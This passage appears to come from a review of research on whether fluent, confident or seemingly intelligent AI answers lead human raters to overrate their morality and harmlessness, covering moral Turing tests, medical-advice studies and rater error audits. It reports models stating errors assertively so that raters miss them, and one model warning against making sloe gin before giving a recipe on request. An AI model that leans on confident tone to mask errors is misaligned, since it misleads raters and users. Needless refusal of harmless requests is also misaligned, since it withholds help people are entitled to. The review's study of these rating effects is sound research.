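In study 1b, which had 739 participants, Tom took a pill that gave him superhuman intelligence. His morality rating rose only from 3.99 to 4.22, while OmegaAI's rose from 2.43 to 3.54. Tom's perceived danger also rose, from 3.34 to 3.98. Other researchers had found that people saw superhuman intelligence from brain technology as a sign of immorality, and Myers and Everett suspect that this was because such enhancement is unnatural. Participants may also have relied less on intelligence to judge Tom because they could assume that a human was ordinarily decent, whereas they knew little else about OmegaAI.

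(The article also says that intelligence made Tom seem less dangerous in study 1a. The averages in the supplement don't show this. They are 3.18 for the unintelligent Tom and 3.40 for the intelligent one, too small a difference to be statistically significant.)

### Understanding morality and caring about it

A smarter AI might well know more about what people consider wrong and be better at predicting who will get hurt, without caring about either. In Studies 2a and 2b, Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action is right or wrong) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, wanting to help, and being fair). They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals are.

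Participants still thought that a more intelligent AI would care more. In study 2b, their ratings of the AI's moral competence rose from 2.22 to 4.73, and their ratings of its moral motivation rose from 2.76 to 4.51. Tom's moral competence ratings rose by a similar amount, from 3.22 to 5.63, but his motivation ratings rose only from 3.94 to 4.78.

The 365 participants in Study 3 rated how much the increase in intelligence would change each quality, from −50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased). On average, they expected the AI's moral competence to rise by 19, its moral motivation by 14, its trustworthiness by 18 and its danger by 13. So at least some people will say, when asked directly, that they expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral and trustworthy, unlike those who told Stellar and Willer that private morality was irrelevant to someone's job.

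People who expected a larger gain in moral motivation also expected a larger gain in trustworthiness. Among people who expected the same gain in motivation, those who expected a larger gain in moral competence expected slightly less trustworthiness. Myers and Everett suggest that these participants pictured an agent that knew more about morality without caring more about it. Landy and colleagues' clever wrongdoer would cause the same unease.

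The distinction also applies to refusals. A refusal that explains who might get hurt shows moral competence, and a rater may take it as evidence that the model wants to protect people.

### Is this a halo, and is it a mistake?

Myers and Everett argue that a halo alone can't explain their results, because it should raise ratings of every good quality by about the same amount. Instead, information about morality changed ratings of intelligence more than the reverse, the effects differed between Tom and the AI, and intelligence raised ratings of moral competence more than ratings of moral motivation. Expecting equal increases seems too strict, since people could have a general good feeling about an intelligent agent and also hold specific beliefs about what intelligence brings. Ratings would then rise unevenly, and a halo would still account for part of the increase.

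A rater who believes that intelligent systems care more about people, and one who just has a good feeling about such systems, could both give an expert-sounding response a higher harmlessness score than its content deserves. The difference between the belief and the feeling may matter more for fixing the problem, because guideline writers can tell raters that a belief is false, but raters will find it harder to correct a feeling they are unaware of.

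The belief may be roughly accurate at present. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable AI models tend to agree more with human moral judgements. They attribute this to developers' safety training rather than to intelligence itself, and note that it could change if a company released a powerful model without such training. They also doubt that agreement with human judgements shows real concern for people. Even if more capable models are usually safer, that is a poor guide to individual responses, and it doesn't help a rater choose the safer of two answers from the same model.

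The before-and-after studies make their purpose fairly obvious, so some participants may have raised their second ratings because they thought they were supposed to. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in studies where each person read about only one level of intelligence. A larger reason for caution is that Myers and Everett's participants read statements about an AI's intelligence but never saw anything it had written. Someone rating AI responses has to infer ability from the wording, and can also judge the content.

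Their figures allow a rough guess at how strong the inference is. In pilot C, the breakthrough raised the AI's intelligence rating by 0.95 points and its morality rating by 0.24, or about a quarter of a point of morality for each point of intelligence. Across the six studies that asked about the AI's overall morality, this ratio runs from about 0.2 in pilot D to 0.5 in pilot B. If wording worked the same way, a response that seemed half a point more intelligent would gain about 0.1 to 0.25 points for morality. Nobody has shown that it does, but the figures suggest that a halo from wording alone would be small.

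### A survey of people who use chatbots

Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, looked for the same link among people who already use chatbots. Their 758 respondents were mostly students in Malaysia, and three quarters used a chatbot at least a few times a week. They read about moral dilemmas that young people might face, such as abortion or a conflict between religion and personal choices, and imagined asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT for advice. They then rated how intelligent, likeable, lively, human-like and autonomous such chatbots seem, and how moral they are.

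People who thought chatbots were more intelligent also tended to think they were more moral. With the other ratings held constant, perceived morality was about 0.2 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of perceived intelligence. Likeability was linked to perceived morality about as strongly. Perceived intelligence had no clear link with how independently the chatbot seemed to act, so respondents apparently didn't need to think a chatbot had a will of its own to credit it with moral ability. The morality questions were mostly about capability, such as telling right from wrong, which makes them closer to Myers and Everett's moral competence than to motivation.

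A survey like this can't show that perceived intelligence caused the higher morality ratings. Someone who has had good moral advice from a chatbot may conclude that it is clever, the inference that Stellar and Willer found. Or a third factor may raise both ratings, such as enthusiasm for chatbots in general or a tendency to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Holding likeability constant removes part of this general approval but probably not all of it. Liew and colleagues also checked that trust in AI and religiosity made little difference to the results, and they acknowledge that collecting every rating from the same people in one sitting could have inflated the links. An experiment avoids these problems by randomly assigning people to read about a more or less intelligent AI. The survey adds little to Myers and Everett's case about causes, but it shows that the link isn't confined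 to British participants.

### Does text that is easy to read seem less harmful?

Wording could also affect harmlessness ratings even if raters don't think about the writer's intelligence. Processing fluency is how easy a text is to read. Psychologists have proposed that easy reading produces a mildly pleasant feeling of familiarity, and that people mistake this feeling for a reaction to the content. If so, something harmful might seem less harmful when its description is easy to read.

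In *Easy on the Mind, Easy on the Wrongdoer* (2009), Laham, Alter and Goodwin found that people judged moral violations less wrong when the text describing them was easier to read than they had come to expect. The contrast with expectation seems to have mattered. If so, raters who read only well-written responses may stop reacting to good writing, and will react most when a well-written response appears next to a badly written one. Comparison would then strengthen the effect of good writing, whereas in Judd's experiments it reversed the effect of competence.

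Song and Schwarz's *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky* (2009) comes closer to harmlessness, because the participants judged physical risk. They read the names of invented food additives and rated those with hard-to-pronounce names, such as Hnegripitrom, as more harmful than those with easier names, such as Magnalroxate. Amusement-park rides with difficult names also seemed more likely to make people sick. Song and Schwarz argued that difficult names feel unfamiliar, and that people associate unfamiliar things with risk.

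The result doesn't seem to carry over to other names. In 2017, Bahník and Vranka found the link between pronunciation and perceived risk again with the original additive names, but not with new ones they had made up. The original result may have come from the particular names, since Hnegripitrom could sound nasty for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to say. Research on AI responses faces the same problem. An experiment with thousands of raters but only five polished responses would give a precise answer about those five, and little reason to expect the same of others. Researchers need many different responses, and an analysis that allows for the chance that a few unusual ones produced the effect.

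Fluency can also conflict with other signs of competence. Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006) replaced ordinary words in application essays with longer synonyms. Readers thought the writers of the wordier versions were less intelligent, and reacted similarly to a more complicated translation of Descartes. So technical vocabulary might make a response seem more or less expert, depending on whether readers think it necessary. Most people would probably recognize that "hemodynamic homeostasis" is unnecessary in advice about exercise. They would find it much harder to tell whether a Latin term in advice about a rash is necessary, and may assume that it is.

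### Does confidence make a source seem better?

Listeners often treat a speaker's confidence as evidence of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone tested it in 2004 with two imaginary financial advisers who estimated the chances that stocks would rise. One gave moderate probabilities that matched how often the stocks rose, while the other gave more extreme ones than the record justified. Most participants preferred the overconfident adviser and thought him more knowledgeable.

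Taking confidence as a sign of knowledge is reasonable when confident people tend to know more, as they often do. It becomes unreliable when someone can easily sound confident without knowing more, and a language model can put any claim in a confident tone. However, the participants judged knowledge, not goodness or safety. Confidence could still raise a harmlessness rating in two steps, by making a response seem more competent and then, through the inference that Myers and Everett studied, better intentioned. The second step looks weak in their data, so the combined effect should be weaker still. For ordinary advice, confidence could affect the rating more directly, since a rater who believes a dose is correct will naturally think it safe.

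Confidence can also make people less credible once others learn that it was misplaced. In experiments that Tenney and colleagues published in 2007, mock jurors judged witnesses who had made a mistake. The mistake hurt witnesses' credibility more if they had been sure of the mistaken detail than if they had admitted doubt about it. After the mistake, a less confident witness could even seem more credible than a confident one. The mock jurors were apparently judging how well each witness's confidence matched their accuracy.

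A rater who spots an error in a confident response might therefore penalize it more than the same error in a cautious one. But jurors in these experiments learned about the mistake from other evidence. A person rating medical answers one after another usually gets no such correction, and has no record of the model's earlier errors to weigh against its tone. The confident answer keeps its advantage unless the rater knows enough to spot the error or takes the time to check.

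## Do people judge polished AI text to be more ethical?

People who read a language model's moral reasoning without knowing who wrote it often rate it as more ethical than a person's. A competence halo could explain this, because the model's text is usually more polished. But its reasons may also be better, and most experiments haven't separated the effect of wording from the effect of reasons. Those experiments also measured virtue, trust, usefulness or agreement rather than harmlessness.

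### GPT-4 against philosophy students

A computer passes a Turing test if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. A moral Turing test uses only questions about right and wrong, and in a comparative version, judges say which answers are morally better. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both versions with a representative sample of US adults. Of the 299 people who completed the survey, 286 passed the attention checks.

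Participants read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts caused harm, such as shooting a dog, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a student on an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. The researchers picked the best answers from 68 students but always used GPT-4's first answer. They also corrected the grammar in both sets, so students' language errors gave GPT-4 no advantage.

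For each pair, participants chose which writer seemed more virtuous, more intelligent and so on, or said they had no preference. The table shows how many more times, on average, participants chose GPT-4 than the students. The effect size *r* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently participants leaned one way. The *r* for each quality is the published *z*-score divided by the square root of the sample size.

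| Quality | GPT-4's average lead, out of ten pairs | Effect size *r* |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 | .74 |
| More rational | 2.40 | .66 |
| Participant agrees more | 2.10 | .59 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 | .57 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 | .46 |
| Fairer | 1.12 | .41 |
| Better person | 1.08 | .41 |
| More compassionate | −0.01 | .01 |

Participants saw no clear difference in how biased or emotional the writers were. Across all ten qualities, *r* was .64, which psychologists call a large effect. This means most participants favoured GPT-4, but only slightly. A roughly average participant might have found GPT-4 more virtuous in four pairs and the student more virtuous in three, with no preference in the rest. GPT-4's overall lead was about twice as large for harmful acts as for breaches of convention.

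A competence halo could produce these results. GPT-4's lead was largest on intelligence and about 0.4 times as large on virtue, a ratio within the range Myers and Everett found when they told people how intelligent an AI was. But the results would look the same if GPT-4's passages really were much cleverer than the students' and slightly more ethical.

Trust in machines can't explain the ratings, because hardly any participants suspected that an AI had written the passages. When Aharoni and colleagues asked who wrote them, only seven people said an AI, and 153 said undergraduates. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. The typical participant was right about seven pairs out of ten, and 80% were right about more than half.

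When asked how the passages differed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, and the students' averaged 324. But participants already knew about the chatbot when they answered, so their answers don't show that wording affected the earlier ratings.

### Did style cause the ratings?

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (Warren, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) argues, in Liew and colleagues' summary, that specialized language and advanced psycholinguistic features predispose readers to see the AI as morally superior. Psycholinguistic features are measurable properties of wording that affect how people take in a text.

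"Drives" is a causal claim, and analyzing the original passages can't establish it, because GPT-4's passages differed from the students' in both style and reasoning. Measuring their language can show that the styles differed, and perhaps that passages with certain features got higher ratings. But with only 20 passages, it would be very hard to tell whether people were responding to those features or to better reasons that came with them.

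One pair is about a man who holds a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student writes that the man hurt an innocent person, had bad intentions, and robbed someone hard-working to feed his addictions. GPT-4 writes that the threat violates the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm. GPT-4's wording is more formal, and its reasoning is arguably better. It names the right that the robber violated, while the student relies on the victim being hard-working, which the scenario doesn't mention and which wouldn't make the robbery any more wrong. A philosophy tutor could reasonably give GPT-4 the higher mark without being swayed by its vocabulary.

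Two members of the original team, Eyal Aharoni and Eddy Nahmias, published a reply in the same journal. Liew and colleagues cite both the reply and the original study for the view that sophisticated wording and structure may affect how intelligent a model seems. The two sides may therefore disagree mainly about how much style explains. The original team had acknowledged that style and content are hard to separate, because readers use word choice to work out what a writer means. They suggested collecting moral responses as illustrations, which would remove wording.

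A more direct test would use a crossed design, rewriting each student's argument in GPT-4's style and each GPT-4 argument in a student's style. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) did part of this in *A moral Turing test*. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two older OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, then had GPT-3.5 shorten davinci-002's answers and add typos. Separate groups of about 77 people read each model's answers, or the edited davinci-002 answers, mixed with the human answers, and said whether they agreed with each decision and with the reasons for it.

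When a dilemma involved harming someone directly, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, participants agreed with the models more than with the human writers. This preference disappeared with the roughened answers, and Garcia and colleagues think linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable a moral judgement seems.

This is weak evidence. The preference was statistically clear only for davinci-003, and the researchers made davinci-002's answers less polished. Among the original answers, neither length nor typos predicted agreement. Davinci-003 may have done well because it gave the answer that most people preferred. In these dilemmas, it was less willing than the human writers to sacrifice one person to save others, and participants tended to reject arguments about the number of lives saved.

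### GPT-4 against a professional ethicist

Even students' best answers are fairly easy to beat. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. Across 50 dilemmas, 900 participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

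Appiah is a professional writer, so the difference in polish was presumably smaller than with the students. Better reasoning could explain the result just as well as better style. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that language models reason about morality far better than the average person does. If he is right, the ratings may not reflect a halo. But ordinary readers' ratings can't show that he is right, because those readers may be unable to tell good reasoning from good prose.

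Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns, so it could have learned from Appiah's answers. To avoid this problem, they used 20 dilemmas published after their version of GPT-4 came out. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that differences in style would matter less.

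People who rated one piece of advice at a time, without knowing its source, found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. The difference was 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, too small to distinguish from zero. Other participants chose between the two and picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Members of the public picked it 59.6% of the time, business students 51.3%, and a panel of ethics scholars and clergy 55.5%. The panel should be the hardest to impress with good prose alone, but only 11 of its members made these choices, too few to show which advice the panel preferred.

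In a larger experiment by Meincke and colleagues, members of the public who didn't know the source chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time. If copying Appiah's style removed most of GPT-4's stylistic advantage, little preference remained. But one example may not have been enough for GPT-4 to match his style, and the researchers acknowledge that participants were judging the advice and its delivery together. They also rated how useful the advice was, and useful advice isn't necessarily ethical.

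### Well-written advice that people dislike

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, give clearer evidence that content matters. They had GPT-4o write four-sentence arguments for the selfish and the unselfish choice in six everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. The selfish argument is that the uncle will probably see breaking the promise as "a smart financial move", while the unselfish one is that keeping the promise builds trust.

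The same model wrote both kinds of advice to the same length, so they were probably about equally polished. Each of the 189 participants, all in the UK, read only one kind. They rated the quality of the unselfish advice at 78.9 out of 100 and that of the selfish advice at 39.2. They also rated the source of the unselfish advice as much more reliable (73.0 against 34.7). Good prose didn't make the selfish advice look good. It may still have raised the ratings a little, but the study had no clumsily written version for comparison.

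The selfish advice influenced people despite its low rating. Those who read it gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read the unselfish advice. In a second study, Landes and colleagues recorded people's answers before and after the advice. The selfish advice changed answers by 22.2 points on average, compared with 14.8 for the unselfish advice. So harmlessness ratings may not reflect how much a response affects its readers.

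The second study also tested whether an adviser's earlier competence matters. Its 490 participants asked a chatbot called AdviceAI questions, and it gave either useful or absurd answers. The absurd version told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useful version's advice at 38.0 and the absurd version's at −33.4. Both versions then gave the same sensibly worded advice about a dilemma, and participants' earlier experience had no detectable effect on how much that advice changed their answers.

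It still affected their opinion of the chatbot. After the final advice, they rated the formerly absurd chatbot at 0.6 and the useful one at 30.5. A reputation for competence can therefore change how people rate an adviser without changing how much they are persuaded. Reputation could affect harmlessness ratings as it did the chatbot ratings, or have little effect, as with persuasion. Harmlessness ratings are supposed to be about a single response, though, and people here seem to have judged the last piece of advice largely separately from the earlier advice.

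In a third study, the chatbot gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, while absurd reasons seemed to make the advice less persuasive. Perhaps readers do little more than check that an argument isn't ridiculous. That would weaken the case that people prefer AI advice because it is better reasoned, but people might still rate good reasons more highly even if they don't find them more persuasive.

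### Changing a chatbot's style directly

*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao varied a chatbot's style. The 447 participants, mostly young, urban and well-educated people in China, first chatted with it about stress for around six minutes. Some talked to a warm, supportive version that used emojis, and others to a formal, logical and efficient version, which Zhang and Zhao called competent.

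Participants then read a dilemma that either put lives at stake or involved less serious harm. The chatbot gave a pre-written recommendation either to accept some harm to prevent more or to cause no harm at all. Participants rated the chatbot's moral agency (whether it can make deliberate choices and answer for them), its moral emotion (whether it can feel or show concern for others) and its trustworthiness.

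Style alone had little effect on how much moral agency or moral emotion people saw in the chatbot. When the stakes were low, people saw more moral emotion in the warm chatbot and generally trusted it more. When lives were at stake, they saw more moral agency and emotion in the competent one, especially if it recommended accepting some harm to prevent greater harm. Zhang thinks people expect a style that suits the situation, and want careful reasoning and accountability when a lot depends on the answer.

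Zhang and Zhao's study is the strongest evidence so far against a simple halo, in which sounding competent makes any response seem more ethical. The comparisons with students and with Appiah can't test for a simple halo because both the advice and the style changed. Zhang and Zhao scripted the recommendations and varied the chatbot's style separately. A simple halo should have raised the competent chatbot's moral ratings overall, but those ratings were not higher overall.

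The experiment doesn't rule out every halo. It compared competence with warmth, and both could make a chatbot seem more moral. If they did so equally, the comparison would show no difference, even though both chatbots seemed more moral than a plain or hesitant one. Zhang and Zhao's competent style was also mainly formal and businesslike. The warm chatbot may have written just as fluently, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about fluency. Moral agency also differs from goodness, since a person can choose to do wrong.

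The high-stakes result is less certain than the overall one and needs repeating, because two styles, two levels of severity and two kinds of recommendation make eight combinations, with an average of about 56 people in each. If the result holds up, it is worrying for safety ratings, because a competent style might raise them most on prompts where a mistake would do the most damage, such as those about overdoses, weapons and suicide.

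### When people know or guess that an AI wrote the text

People like AI advice less when they know where it came from. In the larger experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 642 participants were split between three conditions. Two groups saw advice from an AI and a human expert and chose which was more useful. They chose the AI's in 53.7% of cases when the sources were hidden and 46.8% when they were shown. Only knowledge of the source differed between these groups, so it lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points. The third group saw only the dilemmas and said they would rather have AI advice than a human expert's in 27.4% of cases. That figure isn't strictly comparable, because this group was asked whom they would want advice from.

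Labels can change how much people trust an adviser without changing what they think of the advice. In their first study, Landes and colleagues attributed GPT-4o's advice either to ChatGPT or to an invented philosopher called Frederick Shields. The label did not significantly change how good people thought the advice was or how much it swayed them, but participants rated Shields as more reliable (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100) and, when the advice was unselfish, as more trustworthy. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, likewise found that people trusted human advisers more than AI ones that gave identical advice.

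They also found that people distrust utilitarian advisers, who would accept harm to some people for the greater good. Zhang and Zhao's participants, by contrast, saw slightly more moral emotion in a chatbot that gave this kind of advice. Both results can be true, because an adviser can seem to care about saving lives and still be hard to trust.

In the experiments by Garcia and colleagues, participants guessed the source of each answer, and they were right 64% of the time with davinci-002 and 71% with davinci-003. They generally agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whether or not it had. This doesn't prove that the belief lowered their agreement, because some people may have disliked an answer first and then attributed it to an AI.

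Participants were more likely to attribute an answer to an AI if it was long, had no typos or avoided the first person. Polish could therefore count against a response when readers suspect that a person might have written the alternative, which could hide a competence halo. This penalty shouldn't arise in ordinary AI training, where raters know that a model wrote both responses, so the halo might be stronger in preference data than in studies that ask people to tell humans from machines.

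### Dangerous advice in good prose

Little of the text in these experiments was dangerous. Aharoni and colleagues used passages that explained why acts were or weren't wrong and wouldn't have helped anyone commit them. The Ethicist's readers ask about matters such as infidelity or whether to move someone's unattended beach gear. Zhang and Zhao's dilemmas could involve life and death, but thoughtful people disagree about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, so neither recommendation was clearly unsafe.

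The selfish advice about the laptop comes closest to a harmful response, and people marked it down heavily. But its fault was easy to see because it openly recommended breaking a promise for money. An overdose in a well-written answer about painkillers is much harder to spot, so the laptop result doesn't show that people would notice it.

The participants weren't trained safety raters either. Most were members of the public who judged a few texts without safety guidelines, while a professional may have detailed instructions and hundreds of responses to rate. Training could teach raters to look past good writing, but guidelines that reward clear explanations could make them value it more. Tired raters may also be more likely to skim the reasons and go by their general impression.

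## Do raters miss errors and harms in confident AI answers?

Dangerous advice often contains a factual error, such as too high a dose of a painkiller, and a rater who misses the error will probably miss the danger too. The best evidence that an assertive tone hides errors comes from the experiment in which Hosking and colleagues told models to answer in different tones. It measured accuracy and overall quality but not harmfulness.

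### How assertive answers hide errors

Hosking and colleagues first tested what an overall quality score captures. They gathered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, and another group scored its quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Harmfulness had no measurable effect, but crowdworkers found it in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the result doesn't mean they would ignore it.

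Some of the texts were test items that answered a different prompt from the one shown. Crowdworkers scored these items lower than the texts beside them more than 97% of the time, and rightly called them irrelevant. They also marked the items down for factual errors and self-contradiction, although neither depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression led crowdworkers to expect other faults, which would be a halo effect in reverse. The ratings for factual errors may have a simpler explanation. If the prompt asks about a lamp and the answer describes a kettle, "it holds 1.5 litres" looks like a false statement about the lamp.

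For the tone experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions to the prompts, telling the models to answer cautiously, assertively, in simple words, or in the complex language of an expert. A fifth version had no such instruction. The five versions produced 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations. Separate groups of crowdworkers marked errors, scored quality, and rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error.

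Each cell in the table gives the share of answers in which crowdworkers found an error, followed by the share in which the researchers did.

| Instruction to the model | Factual error | Misstates the prompt | Repeats itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3%, 20.3% | 5.0%, 15.2% | 3.2%, 5.1% |
| Cautious | 7.1%, 12.5% | 8.5%, 14.6% | 2.3%, 4.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2%, 24.6% | 2.6%, 19.3% | 1.2%, 10.5% |
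| Simple words | 5.1%, 25.0% | 4.1%, 16.7% | 0.3%, 1.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4%, 18.6% | 2.4%, 10.2% | 3.2%, 15.2% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers in every version of the answers, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. The error rate reported by crowdworkers fell from 7.1% for cautious answers to 2.2% for assertive ones, while the rate reported by the researchers rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. The gap grew from 5.4 to 22.3 percentage points.

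The size of that increase is uncertain because the researchers checked at most about 60 answers in each version. The rise in their figure comes from only seven or eight answers and could be chance. The crowdworkers' figures are based on about 300 answers per version and are more reliable. Even if cautious and assertive answers contained errors equally often, crowdworkers still reported errors about five percentage points less often in the assertive ones.

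Crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and to judge each kind of error separately. But the job paid 60 pence per pair of answers and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes to check two answers for seven kinds of error. Few people could look up every claim in that time, and an assertive tone may have persuaded workers that they didn't need to.

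Lack of knowledge can't explain all the missed errors. Raters can tell that a summary misstates an article, or that a guide repeats itself, just by reading what is on the screen. Crowdworkers still reported these faults less often in assertive answers than in cautious ones, while the researchers found them more often. This looks like Nisbett and Wilson's strong halo, in which an impression changes how people judge something they can see for themselves. Alternatively, raters may read an answer less carefully once it sounds authoritative.

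Complex, expert language seems to have misled crowdworkers about facts less than confidence did. They reported factual errors about equally often in simple and complex answers (5.1% and 4.4%), and the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones. The effects of language and confidence are hard to separate fully, because crowdworkers also tended to rate simply worded answers as less assertive.

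These figures don't include hit and false-alarm rates, so they can't show whether assertiveness made crowdworkers more lenient or less discerning. The content also changed with the tone, so errors in the assertive answers may have been harder to spot for reasons other than tone.

### Assertiveness and overall quality

Answers that seemed more assertive got higher quality scores (a correlation of .68), as did answers that seemed more complex (.53). Different people rated quality and assertiveness, so one person's general impression can't have produced the link between them. But the wording of the question may have inflated it, because crowdworkers rated how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and good answers are usually more persuasive. Instructing the model to be assertive raised quality scores only slightly, while the cautious answers scored lowest, so raters may be penalizing hesitation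 more than they reward confidence.

Errors lowered the overall score more among crowdworkers who checked for errors first than among those who gave only the score. Quality scores also rose with length until answers became repetitive.

Hosking and colleagues also found that, at the same quality score, Meta's Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Meta trained Llama 2 with RLHF, while Cohere trained Command on preference scores in a different way, so RLHF might have raised assertiveness more than quality. The researchers call this preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

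The tone experiment shows a halo on accuracy, which extends to harmlessness only where the harm comes from a factual error. None of this evidence shows a halo on safety. The researchers dropped harmfulness from the experiment because it was too rare to study, which is unsurprising when models are summarizing news and describing products.

The experiment would also need changes to test harmlessness. In one example, a user asks how to make sloe gin. With no added instruction, Llama 2 warned that the drink might be illegal or toxic and advised against making it. When told to be assertive, it cheerfully began giving a recipe. A harmlessness rater comparing those two answers would be reacting to different advice as well as a different tone.

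### Wrong medical advice

Medical answers come closer to testing harmlessness, since following a wrong one can injure someone. Shekar and colleagues asked 96 people to judge answers without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often they judged an answer valid, and their average ratings from 1 to 5 for trust and for willingness to follow the advice.

| Source of the answer | Valid | Trust | Would follow |
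|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The differences in willingness to follow the advice were not statistically significant. People were also about equally inclined to look for more information or seek medical attention after each kind of answer. They were imagining themselves as the patient, so the results don't show what they would do when ill.

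An AI answer could be labeled "low accuracy" without being dangerous. Four physicians had judged whether each answer was accurate by choosing yes, maybe or no, and an answer could get the label with one yes and three maybes. The physicians may also have been too harsh. Three of them later also rated the doctors' answers, knowing which answers came from AI, and rated the AI answers significantly less accurate. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference. Some of the trust that looks misplaced may therefore have been reasonable.

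The AI's tone was not especially confident either. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said "No" and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. The AI said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. If people trusted answers like that, they probably did so because the answers were easy to read rather than because they sounded assertive.

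*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) found people considerably better at rejecting bad medical advice. Its 115 participants read 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a feverish child. Five of the replies were inaccurate. On average, 58% of participants disagreed that these were accurate, and 23% agreed. Only 14% disagreed that the accurate replies were accurate. Inaccuracy lowered trust by about two points on a seven-point scale. Participants did worst on the headache with disturbed vision, where 36% accepted the inaccurate reply.

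Signal detection theory allows a rough comparison of the two studies if rejecting a bad answer counts as a hit and rejecting a good one as a false alarm. For the AI answers used by Shekar and colleagues, the hit rate was 13% and the false alarm rate was 5%, which give a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.5 and a criterion (*c*) of about 1.4. For Denecke and Gabarron, the rates were 58% and 14%, which give a sensitivity of about 1.3 and a criterion of about 0.5. Participants in both studies were reluctant to reject answers, but much more so in the study by Shekar and colleagues.

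Much of the difference may come from how easy the errors were to spot. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI system write deliberately inaccurate replies, whereas the earlier errors were unintended. The scenarios also came in a fixed order, and participants apparently saw an accurate reply to the same problem just before each inaccurate one. They could therefore check one against the other, much as raters can when comparing two responses.

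Tone made little difference in this study, which seems to contradict Hosking and colleagues. But participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its reply was meant to be tentative, so the study barely tested the effect of perceived confidence. The researchers also didn't vary tone, accuracy and disclaimers independently, and they present their results as exploratory. The study provides stronger evidence that people notice some medical errors than that tone doesn't matter.

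In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study in Nigeria, clinicians rated health workers' replies to patients as safer when the workers had help from a GPT model. The ratings don't show whether the help made the advice safer, made it read better, or both. The clinicians had no specific instructions to look for invented facts. Their agreement on safety was .44 to .50, where 1 is perfect, which was lower than their agreement on the other qualities they rated. When even clinicians find safety hard to judge, their general impression of a reply can influence the score more.

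### When the danger depends on the user

Raters can't detect some harms by reading a response carefully, because the harm depends on who the user is. *Safe for Whom?* gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event. The chatbot suggests a moderate calorie deficit, more exercise and at least 1,200 calories a day. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but risky for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

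The researchers took health and finance answers from three leading models and had them scored for safety from 1 to 7, with and without a description of the user. Without the description, the average scores were between 4.6 and 5.1, around the point labelled safe. When the description was of a highly vulnerable user, the same answers averaged between 2.8 and 3.2, around somewhat unsafe. For the least vulnerable users, the scores given without a description were slightly too low.

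The evaluator was a language model, OpenAI's o3. People with professional experience in health care or finance wrote the user profiles but did not rate the answers. So the study can't show to what extent human raters would make this mistake, although a human rater who knows nothing about the user would lack the same information. There seems to be no comparable study of people rating unsafe financial advice.

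Only the evaluator's knowledge changed, while the wording stayed the same, so the overestimate is not a competence halo either. But it shows where a weak halo could do the most damage, since a rater who can't see the user's circumstances has to guess how the advice will turn out. Better prompts solve only part of the problem, because a gap remained even when the researchers added details that users said they would disclose, or details that professionals considered important for safety.

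### Persuasive explanations and invented references

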